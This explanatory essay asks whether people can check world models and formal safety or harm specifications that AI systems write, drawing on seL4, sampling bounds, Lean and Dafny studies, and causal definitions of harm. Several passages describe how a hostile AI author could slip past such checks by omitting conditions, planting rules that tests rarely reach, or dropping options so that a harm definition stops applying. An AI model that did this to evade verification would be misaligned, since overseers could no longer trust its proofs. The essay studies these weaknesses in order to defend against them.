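The water tank from the earlier example shows how a limit on error can work. The program opens the valve when the level is below 8, and at most 1 unit then flows in during a step. Suppose the sensor's reading can be wrong by up to *e* units. The true level when the valve opens is then below 8 + *e*, and after the step it is below 9 + *e*. Since the tank holds 10 units, people can prove that it never overflows if *e* is at most 1. To find out whether *e* is at most 1, they have to compare the sensor with a more reliable instrument.

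The other layers can be divided in a similar way:

| Layer | What people can prove | What they have to measure or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The machine code does what the program does | Whether the processor carries out instructions as the model describes |
| Runtime, start-up code and assembly code | The code meets its own specification | Any code they have not yet proved correct |
| Chip design | The circuit carries out each instruction as specified | Whether the factory built that circuit |
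| Finished chip | The system tolerates a stated number of faults | How often faults occur, and whether they occur together |
| Sensors and valves | The system is safe if errors stay within a limit | How large the errors are |
| Outside connections | Nothing forbidden passes through the connections in the model | Whether the real system has any others |

seL4's developers believe that people could in theory eliminate all the specific assumptions on their list. Research groups have already verified assembly code and code that manages hardware, though combining such proofs in a single framework is still hard. But the developers also accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to test these by other means.

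A cosmic ray can change a value in a computer's memory. A proof that assumes the computer always works correctly does not cover this. People could use three computers that vote on every result, and prove that the majority is right whenever no more than one computer fails. They would still have to measure how often the computers fail. If each one fails in one hour out of every 1,000, independently of the others, two or more will fail in the same hour about three times in a million hours.

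Measurement can also reveal that the hardware makes a proof impossible. One program can sometimes learn another's secrets from timing, because each program leaves traces in the processor's caches and other internal stores, and these traces affect how fast the next program runs. An operating system could prevent this by clearing the stores whenever it switches programs. Sison (2026) describes tests by Ge, who found that x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for clearing many of these stores. Some of the features that used them could not be switched off either, so some leaks were impossible to close. seL4 now has a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, but it does not cover timing. An untrusted author could therefore write a program that leaks secrets through timing even though the proof is valid.

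Measurements also predict failures caused by an attacker less reliably than accidental ones. A failure rate measured at room temperature may not hold when an attacker overheats the chip. As with several proof checkers, a single attacker may be able to make all three computers fail together.

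## Is an AI-written model of the world easier to check than to write?

The water tank in the earlier proof never overflows as long as at most 1 unit of water enters per step. Suppose the tank has no lid and a storm adds 3 units in one step. If the level was 7.9, it rises to 10.9, and the tank, which holds 10, overflows. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a description of the tank that left out rain.

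Suppose an AI wrote the description. It may have left out the rain by mistake, because nobody mentioned that the tank was open, or deliberately, to cause a flood. The proof checker accepts the proof in both cases, so people must check separately that at most 1 unit enters. The standard reply to the circularity objection applies to world models only if that check is manageable and works even against a dishonest author.

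### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. People have to check different things at different levels.

| Level | World model | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI system's training | Only how the system behaves |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | Whether its predictions match observations |
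| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates models of cause and effect, with probabilities | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have made, for example in the scientific literature |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect, possibly written by AI, that human experts audit in full | Every assumption, by reading it and comparing it with what they know |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The proof, which a proof checker can do, and the physics |
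| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | Only the proof |

Level 5 would remove the problem, but few useful safety claims hold in every possible world. "The program never orders the valve to open when the reading is 8 or more" is true wherever the program runs as written, but "The tank never overflows" is false in possible worlds where rain overfills the tank.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. At level 3, the experts have to read everything, so a saboteur can't hide one false line among 10,000 that nobody reads. But an expert can read "at most 1 unit enters" and find it reasonable. Omissions are even harder to catch, because if the program leaves out rain, there is no line about rain to read.

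### What a successful test establishes

"At most 1 unit ever enters in a step" is a Π₁ claim, like "this program is safe". A single storm that brings in more than 1 unit would refute it, if the gauge works, but no number of dry days can prove it. People can prove some such claims about programs because a program's code determines what it does on every run, but nobody has a text that determines the weather in this way.

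Tests can still put an upper bound on how often a model is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in a fraction *p* of all steps, and people compare it with reality in *n* steps that they pick independently at random. The chance that they find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if they check *n* steps and find no error, they can be 95% confident that *p* is at most about 3/*n*, since a larger *p* would have given them less than a 5% chance of finding none. To show with this confidence that a model is wrong at most once in a million steps, they need to check about three million steps without finding an error, which takes almost six years at one step a minute.

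Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that the failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. This is a little generous, because a vehicle with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would still have a 37% chance of passing the test without a failure. More seriously, they point out that the result may hold only under the conditions of the test. Once human drivers are used to autonomous vehicles, they may start to drive more aggressively around them.

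Small error rates also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof shows that the AI system is safe in the model for *n* steps, people should believe that it will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This requires that the chance of an error at each step is at most *ε* given that the model was right at every earlier step. With *ε* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the result is about 0.37. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof doesn't support a higher figure. Raising the figure to 0.99 requires an *ε* of about 0.00001, which would take about 300,000 error-free trials to establish.

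Another option is to verify the system for only a short period of operation, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes again. For 100 steps with *ε* = 0.001, the figure is about 0.90. But ten such periods in a row bring it back to 0.37 unless people use the breaks to improve the model.

### When the author can predict the tests

These calculations treat the tests as a fair sample of the situations that matter, but a hostile author can make sure that they aren't. If people will test a model of the tank against the weather of the past ten years, the author can write one that fits those ten years but is wrong about heavier storms. Testing three million more ordinary steps won't expose the error. The 3/*n* bound is still correct, but it limits errors only in the kind of weather the testers sampled. If the same AI also controls the system, it may be able to choose actions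 that lead to the untested conditions.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured how much damage a gap in the tests can do. Language models wrote the rules of board games as code, which a planning program used to choose its moves. Aguilar Martín accepted the code if it made no mistakes on a sample of randomly played games. One game, a small chess variant, had a tie-break rule that gave the win to the player with more pieces if the game reached 100 moves. This rule decided about 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. If a rule comes up in a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that a sample of *N* games misses it is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, which is about 36% for this rule and a sample of 40 games.

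GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 models of this game from instructions that left out the tie-break rule. Nine passed the test because the rule never came up in the sample. Against an opponent with the true rules, a planner using one of those nine scored about 35% on average, while a planner with the true rules scored about 50%. Such a model could still be right about more than 98% of the positions the planner considered. More examples did not help, because the language models encoded the rules they were given and never inferred the missing one.

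Aguilar Martín removed the rule on purpose for this experiment, so no saboteur was involved. But a saboteur would look for this kind of rule, one that rarely comes up in tests but is decisive when the model is used. Aguilar Martín also built an extreme case by hand, a game called Beacon, in which a faulty component for working out hidden information passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game.

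For Beacon, replacing just one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game played by a trusted planner was enough to fix the problem: the component made four errors and failed. Testers should therefore check a model in the situations that the system will actually reach. They need a trustworthy way to find those situations and something to compare the model with, and games provide both. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín could check a model in all 5,478 positions that can occur, and found no error that would matter to a planner. The weather has no such list of positions, and no official rulebook to compare a model with.

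### How accurate AI-written models are

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent measurement in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written descriptions into formal models that list the people or machines involved, what each can do and what may happen next. For nine simple games, they had reference models to compare with the results.

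Of 135 attempts at these games, 134 passed a strict audit of internal consistency, which checked, for example, that the probabilities of all outcomes added up to 1. Only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. On a scale from 0 (no shared structure) to 1 (a perfect match), the average score was 0.37. Claude Opus 5 passed the audit every time but had the lowest average, 0.17, mostly because it added things that weren't in the reference. In one game it invented bid amounts that the instructions ruled out. In more open-ended situations, most of the language models instead left out things that the reference contained.

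The scoring method penalises sensible differences in how a situation is divided into states, so these figures are not error rates. When all five language models disagreed with the reference on the same game, Djaffal and colleagues suspected that the description allowed several reasonable models. They did not test whether plans based on the faulty models would have caused harm. But if even a simple game has several reasonable models, people who check an AI's model of a hospital can't expect to have one correct answer to compare it with.

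An automatic checklist of the models' content could not replace comparison with a reference. All 135 game models passed it, including those structured very differently from the reference. When Djaffal and colleagues changed only whether a scenario named its country, the structure of the resulting models often changed, but the checklist scores hardly did.

Other experiments mostly found mistakes that are easier to deal with. In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (2025), GPT-4o wrote correct models for three of five tasks with robot grippers. Its errors in the other two were slips, such as writing a ball's name instead of its position. *PDDLCoder* (2026) tested language models on a formal language for planning problems. The models written with DeepSeek V4 Flash produced applicable plans for 89.6% of the problems, while Llama 4 Scout wrote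 valid syntax in only 6.6% of cases. A program can detect invalid syntax, so these failures waste time but don't mislead anyone.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, says one advantage of models written in code is that people can inspect, replay and verify them independently. That is an improvement on a simulator that nobody can read. But replaying the code shows only what follows from its assumptions. The tank model leaves out rain, and replaying it will not reveal the omission.

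### Models that come with a proof

At level 4, the generation–verification asymmetry partly returns, because whether a model is a *sound abstraction* of accepted physics is a mathematical question. In the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues use, *X* is a set of detailed states, such as the positions and speeds of all the molecules in the tank. *A* is a set of coarser states, such as "the level is between 7 and 8". A relation *a* links each detailed state to the coarse states that describe it. The detailed system changes according to *f*, and the model according to *g*. The model is a sound abstraction if

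*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*,

where one reads each side from left to right. On the left, the detailed system takes a step and people then describe the result in coarse terms. On the right, they describe the starting state in coarse terms and then let the model take a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side has to allow everything that the left side does. (In the full definition, *f* and *g* give probabilities for the next state.)

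A sound model must allow everything that can happen, though it may also allow things that never do. If a storm can raise the level from 7.9 to 10.9, the model has to allow a step from "between 7 and 8" to "between 10 and 11". Because every step in the detailed system has a counterpart in the model, if no series of steps in the model leads to an overflow, none does in the detailed system. The seL4 proof used the same idea to connect C code with a shorter specification.

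An untrusted AI could therefore write both the model and a proof that the model includes everything the physics allows. A sound proof checker would reject the proof if the model left something out. People would have to trust the laws of physics, which the AI did not write and physicists have tested for decades, but not the AI's simplification of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach "very ambitious" and expect producing and verifying such models to take an immense amount of computation. They would reduce that amount by building models in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. The specification would also have to require that the AI system never creates conditions in which the accepted theories might fail.

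Even unlimited computing power would leave a second problem. The laws of physics determine how a state changes, but people also need to know which state the world is in. Somebody has to look at the tank to know whether it has a lid, because the physics of water doesn't settle that. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule's toxicity to humans, which depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. People have to learn those facts from observation, which brings back all the limits of sampling, and a hostile author can supply false facts about cells as easily as about storms.

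### The dispute over known physics

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model, and that people can't collect the data such models would need. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, and the verification did not address the rest.

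Dickson's other main example is the proposal to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. He thinks the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro replied that the physics of everyday life is already complete, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for all ordinary experience. According to Omohundro, these theories correctly predict the result of every experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, except in extreme gravity, such as near a black hole. Chemical bonds, by comparison, involve less than 10 electronvolts. Engineers also have well-tested models, and some researchers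 are now translating such models into Lean.

Another participant objected that nobody can compute what the Standard Model implies about turbulence or most materials, so nobody would notice if it were wrong about them. In this view, engineers use approximations that differ between applications and fill the gaps with measurements, rather than deriving their models from fundamental physics. A third participant, who had worked on molecular simulations, defended Omohundro's claim about physics but thought the objector was probably right about formal verification. That seems the best reading of the dispute, because even if we are confident that the equations are right, a level 4 model still needs a chain of proofs from them to the tank.

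Omohundro's better argument was that people can prove things about a system without simulating it. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*, where *m* is the mass, *x* the distance from the resting point and *k* the stiffness of the spring. If *v* is the speed, the energy is *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*². Its rate of change is *mv* × d*v*/d*t* + *kxv* = −*kxv* + *kxv* = 0, so the energy never changes. Since ½*kx*² cannot be more than *E*, the weight can never be further than √(2*E*/*k*) from its resting point. Energy plays the same role here as the invariant in the proof about the tank. It limits how far the weight can ever move without predicting where the weight will be at any moment.

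Omohundro generally advises designing systems so that such proofs exist. A critic doubted that anything as complicated as a large neural network has an equally neat invariant. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict, and proposed limiting what they can do and proving that they stay within those limits. A reader of Dickson's essay also objected that some of the proposals are much narrower than the ones the essay attacks. For example, proving that a machine will not make any pathogen on a given list does not require simulating a body.

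Dickson also wrote that there was good evidence AI would help with proofs, but much less that it would help with models. Two years later, AI systems solve nearly all the tasks in some collections of formal proofs, while the language models that Djaffal and colleagues tested matched the reference for a simple game about a fifth of the time. These results measure different things, but they fit his expectation.

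### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, put his objection more briefly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He tells people who propose a world model, a specification and a verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". They still have to convince him that the model matches the real world well enough. He would rather they spent the time working directly on which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't be a problem.

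Dalrymple and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only guaranteed safe AI needs assumptions, but it does not answer the circularity objection, which is about who supplies the assumptions. Explicit assumptions are useful if people can judge them. The seL4 developers wrote a short list of assumptions, and an engineer can investigate each one. An AI-written model of a city's water supply might contain thousands, many of them about things that no reviewer has measured.

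A model can also explicitly represent what its author doesn't know. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function *m*: *S* × *A* → 𝒫(Δ(*O* × *S*)), where *A* is the set of actions the AI system can take. Given a state of the world and an action, the function returns a *set* of probability distributions over what the AI will observe and what state comes next. Each distribution describes ordinary chance, as with a die. The set can include several distributions when nobody knows which is right, and a cautious guarantee then has to hold for all of them.

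A cautious model is easier to check than a precise one. It is very hard to say whether tomorrow's rain will add exactly 0.4 units to the tank, but a hydrologist can judge much more easily whether it could add more than 20, without trusting whoever suggested the figure. Checking therefore regains some of its advantage over writing when the author only has to propose a limit and people can compare it with independent knowledge.

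The disadvantage of a more cautious model is that it supports fewer proofs. If rain can add 3 units in any step and the tank may not drain, four wet steps add 12 units, and no program for the valve can prevent an overflow. An AI searching for a safety proof would rightly fail to find one. Knowing this helps the owners, who need a lid or an overflow pipe.

People are the hardest thing to model this way. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing the things each person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every combination. This works well for an operator who may press any button on a control panel at any time, but badly for a chatbot. The things someone might do after reading an answer include terrible ones, so no answer is provably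 safe unless some of those are left off the list, and somebody would then have to justify the omissions.

In the online discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asked for a sketch of how to produce such a cautious model of human psychology. Another called it "risible" to claim that models of this kind could be both sound and informative. The second reader approved of monitoring AI systems while they run, but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed in the guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring can reveal that it isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup system to take over when this happens. If a gauge shows 1.2 units entering the tank in one step, the model is wrong and the backup can close the valve. But if the first sign of trouble is the storm that raises the level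 from 7.9 to 10.9, the warning comes too late to prevent the flood.

### Could people build a model as good as a dangerous AI's?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can become powerful enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which requires it to predict what its actions will lead to.

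This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic for useful predictions, but it doesn't show that people could check such a model. The AI's knowledge may exist only in the numbers of a neural network, which nobody can read, and the system best able to write that knowledge down is the untrusted AI itself.

The attacker also needs to know less. It needs only one plan that works, so it can choose one that avoids whatever it can't predict. It can also watch the results and adjust. A safety proof has to cover everything that the AI system might do. This is again the difference between Σ₁ and Π₁ claims, and here it favours the attacker.

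Defenders can make the world model easier to check by allowing the AI fewer actions. The tank program has two commands, open and closed, and people can work out what each might do in any weather. An AI that may send any email to anyone has far more possible effects. A gatekeeper could refuse every action whose effects the world model does not cover, but for a system that works with people this might mean refusing nearly everything. So the argument supports guarantees more strongly for systems with a narrow range of actions than for general-purpose assistants.

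### Where the research has gone

In an online discussion, Dalrymple wrote that finding proofs will require both powerful AI and a good framework for building world models out of parts. He called the framework "the hard part" and recommended working on it first.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme that Dalrymple led and now advises, originally aimed to give quantitative safety guarantees for AI in computer-controlled physical systems. It has since made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications and put more effort into mathematical tools. ARIA explains the change as a response to the rapid progress of AI, so it is not an admission that modelling the physical world has failed. But the change moves the work towards computer systems, which are easier to model than storms or cells.

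ARIA's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, still lists scientific modelling as a possible application. One of its research questions is how people and AI can work together effectively to write and review formal material.

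## Can people check a formal definition of safety or harm that an AI has written?

A sorting program takes a list such as 3, 1, 2 and returns the same numbers in ascending order. Suppose an AI writes this specification for one:

For any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

This specification is an exact translation of "the output is in ascending order". But a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification also needs a clause about which numbers the output must contain.

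That clause is also easy to get wrong. If it only requires the output to be as long as the input, the program can turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If it also requires every number in the output to occur in the input, the program can still return 1, 1, 1. The correct clause requires every number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

A proof checker will accept a valid proof about any of these specifications. People can still find the mistake from a single pair of input and output, because anyone who sees the input 3, 1, 2 next to an empty output knows that something is wrong. Showing that a specification is right takes more than one pair, because the specification has to give the right verdict on all of them.

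### What people have to read

A statement can also mislead readers because of a definition they haven't looked at. Rute (2025) gave a two-line example in *A better Lean checker*. The first line makes Lean treat addition of whole numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's kernel correctly accepts the proof, because under the new definition the statement means that 1 × 0 = 0. But Lean's usual commands for inspecting a theorem still display "1 + 0 = 0".

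Rute proposed comparing an untrusted proof with a reference statement that someone else has written independently, tested and, ideally, inspected by hand. Lean's comparator tool now does this with its challenge file, which prevents the trick with addition only if the file is right. If an AI also writes that file, people can still skip the proof, but they have to read the statement in the file and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions.

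People can save a lot of reading by checking only a theorem's statement and not its proof. In the same discussion, Niels Voss wrote Fermat's Last Theorem as a single line of Lean and suggested that a trusted computer could supply the statement and load an untrusted proof from a file. The statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, while the known proof takes well over a hundred pages. For a safety proof, the statement may be the long part. A theorem that a treatment plan never harms a patient would need definitions of organs, drugs, doses and injuries, and people might have to read thousands of lines to understand it.

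Even in mathematics, this reading can lag behind the proofs. Kang and Kim note this about the October 2026 manuscripts, whose catalogue still lists its review status as unchecked.

### How often AI gets a clear statement wrong

*Beyond Type-checking*, a 2026 paper on evaluating AI-written specifications, uses the term "intent-specification gap" for the difference between what a person wants and what the formal text requires. Even short statements can have such a gap. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the calculus theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (The set of real numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, is compact.) One is correct. Another omits the requirement that the set is not empty, which makes it false, because a function has no maximum on an empty set.

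The remaining version swaps "some" and "every". The theorem should mean that at some point, the function is at least as high as at every other point. The swapped version means only that for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as high. That is trivially true, because every point is as high as itself.

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Nobody could prove the false version in a consistent theory, so it would at least cause trouble later. The trivial version is more dangerous because an AI could prove it immediately. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, 19% of an AI system's translations changed the meaning.

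Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Compilation* on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated them into Lean and could use Lean's error messages to correct its work. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also satisfied two AI judges that compared them with the originals. Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that Lean had accepted but the judges had rejected, and by majority vote found 54 wrong. So at least 27% of the translations Lean accepted did not have the intended meaning.

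Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had produced itself in one attempt. A closer review found that only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations were wrong. The reviewers were also AI systems, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own work. Zhang and colleagues had checked the method against human verdicts on an older system's translations, where it did about as well as a human reviewer.

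Specifications of programs have the same problem. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for writing verified programs in Dafny. On a standard set of programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes what must be true when the program finishes. Dafny had shown, for example, that these programs eventually stop, but not that they return the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification.

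That last figure makes the method look worse than it is, because its designers never asked for postconditions and a postcondition can be good without referring to a separate document. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" score. Their own system requires every program to have a postcondition tied to a specification, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed tests withheld from it. If the tests and the software tools are correct, the specifications for those programs left out something the tests required.

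An AI may also work from an existing program when it writes a specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that a faulty program can mislead the AI into writing a specification that doesn't reveal how the program differs from the written requirements. More elaborate prompts did not fully solve this. If a specification only describes what a faulty program does, the program will satisfy it.

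All these studies measured honest mistakes, so they say little about a deceptive author.

### Ways to check a specification

The most direct check is for people to read the specification, but even experts may miss subtle errors, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). Experts can also disagree. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, any two of the three human reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the translations in one sample. One textbook statement was that a certain function respects multiplication and never gives the same value for two different inputs. The Lean version stated only the second property, because the first was already part of the definition of that type of function. Two reviewers rejected this version and one accepted it. Eighteen of the 227 original statements were themselves false as written or had lost necessary context.

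Another check is to have a person or another AI translate the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original. A good translation of the swapped calculus theorem would sound so trivial that readers would notice. But a translator who relies on familiar names can repeat the author's deception. In Rute's example, such a translator would write "one plus zero is zero" without mentioning that "plus" now means "times".

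People can also test a specification on examples. Vempaty and colleagues describe a method called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on both right and wrong answers. A good postcondition accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition only requires a number that is at least 0. For the list 5, 3, 7, the postcondition accepts the right answer, 7, but it also accepts 0, a mistake that testers would miss if they tried only right answers.

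The assumptions in a specification need testing too. If a sorting specification applies only when the input is already in order, a program that does nothing satisfies it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore measures separately how well a specification describes what a program may assume and what the program must achieve.

A stronger check is to ask for a proof of something that should follow from the specification. From the correct sorting specification, one can prove that the output is as long as the input and that each input has only one acceptable output, since two ordered lists with the same numbers, equally often, must be identical. Neither can be proved if the specification only requires the output to be in order, because the empty list would then be acceptable for any input. An untrusted AI can write these proofs, and people only have to decide which consequences to expect.

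The same approach works when two teams write a specification separately. An AI can look for a proof that the two versions are equivalent. If they aren't, an example on which they differ shows that at least one is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, automatic tools proved 113 of 183 pairs of translations equivalent and left the other 70 undecided. Each pair included one translation that an expert had confirmed. A proof of equivalence won't reveal a clause that both teams forgot.

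Software can check for some common defects, such as assumptions that nothing could satisfy. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) concludes that finding many others requires understanding what the statement is meant to say. It also notes that seL4's developers needed many rounds of revision to make their specification match the behaviour they intended.

A hostile author can prepare for the examples and consequences it expects people to try, so none of these checks is as reliable as checking a proof. They still give people an advantage when the requirement is short and clear. Someone who can't write a fast sorting program can understand both clauses of its specification and recognise a badly sorted list.

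### Eight levels of specification

That advantage depends on people knowing what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, and the levels differ in who decides what counts as safe.

| Level | Safety specification | Who decides what counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges | The judges |
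| 2 | A text in ordinary language | An AI system whose workings nobody can read |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | The people who write the rules |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks that link human concepts to physical states | Partly those neural networks |
| 5 | A specification built from parts that AI wrote and people have audited in full | The people who audit the parts |
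| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety, which take great effort to express | The people who write the rules |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want in any situation | Left open |

The requirement that a tank never overflows belongs at level 3. A rule that no patient may suffer an injury might be at level 4, with a neural network classifying bodily states as injuries or not. People could read the rule but not the network's criteria for an injury.

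The circularity objection is about Level 5. Level 5's safety depends on the audit, and people can audit a part only if they can tell whether it is right. It is much harder to tell whether a definition of "harm" is right than whether a definition of "sorted" is.

### A causal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues refer to the definition of harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Halpern is also one of Dalrymple's co-authors. The test for whether an action harmed someone is roughly as follows.

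1. Describe the situation with a causal model. This is a list of variables with equations that determine how they affect one another.
2. Let one variable stand for the outcome for the person. Give every possible outcome a utility between 0 (worst) and 1 (best).
3. Choose a default utility *d*, which is roughly what the person could reasonably expect.
4. Check that the actual outcome *o* is worse than the default, so that *u*(*o*) < *d*.
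5. Look for an alternative action and a better outcome *o*′ such that the actual action, rather than the alternative, caused *o* rather than *o*′. If there is such a pair, the action harmed the person.

Step 5 needs a test for causation. In the model, replace the action with the alternative. While doing so, one may hold any of the other variables at the values they actually had. If some choice of variables to hold fixed leads to *o*′, the action was a cause. (Another condition removes irrelevant parts when a cause combines several events.)

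Beckers and colleagues also define *strict harm*, which further requires that the alternative would not really have made things worse. This comparison replaces the action and holds nothing else fixed.

The definition works well in a standard example from philosophy. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. Many people would define harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. By their definition, the heart attack did not harm Batman, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

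In the causal model, Batman dies if his heart stops or if the cannonball kills him, and the cannonball can kill him only if his heart is still beating. It did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and if the default is that he stays alive, it also harmed him.

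### The drowning soldier

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives an example in which the same step leads to a disputed verdict. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could try to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is and the soldier is shot dead, but he would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue.

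The sharpshooter who was waiting for a rescue attempt did not shoot. If we hold that fixed and suppose the officer attempts a rescue, nobody shoots the soldier and he lives. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier by not trying. Richens and colleagues find this implausible, since trying would not have saved him. But if we forbid holding such facts fixed, the definition gives the wrong answer about Batman's heart attack.

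Richens and colleagues prefer to compare the actual outcome with what would have happened under a chosen default action. By this test the officer did no harm, because the soldier would also have died after a rescue attempt. Beckers and colleagues object that this approach can miss real harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug, the obvious default action is the one the doctor took, so the comparison shows no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that one can compare the drug with no treatment instead.

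Someone still has to choose the comparison, and the causal model doesn't always determine it. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, someone shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly before a murderer can torture him to death. The equations and the ranking of the outcomes are the same in both stories. Yet it seems natural to say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not. So a definition that uses only the equations and the ranking must give the wrong answer for one of the stories.

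### Why "harm" is harder to check than "sorted"

Whoever reviews an AI-written definition of harm will face these choices in ordinary cases too. Beckers and colleagues compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States with one who leaves none in Europe. The causal model and the utilities can be identical in both cases. But American waiters depend on tips, so it is reasonable to set the default at receiving one. Under that default, the customer harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer did no harm. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), sets the default at 0.2 because a 20% tip is customary.

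Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, and the definition lets them state exactly what they disagree about. This is useful in a debate, but a safety proof needs one value for the default. If an AI chooses that value, it has settled a moral question, and no test case can show that it chose wrongly. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such criteria to collective deliberation.

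Even people who agree about values can reach different verdicts if they use different world models. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car suddenly detects a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. In the manufacturer's model, the car has only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. Under that model, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since the alternative was worse. Bob's model includes a third option, alerting him, and he believes he could then have avoided both the fence and the other car. If he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

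An untrusted author could exploit this. Suppose the specification forbids strict harm, and a program always steers into the fence in this situation. The program has a valid safety proof under the two-option model but not under the three-option model. By leaving out an option, the author can change what counts as "harm" without changing its definition. People therefore can't approve the definition first and check the world model separately.

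Checking is harder for general-purpose systems. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the world, so the rule would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to find out what it believes.

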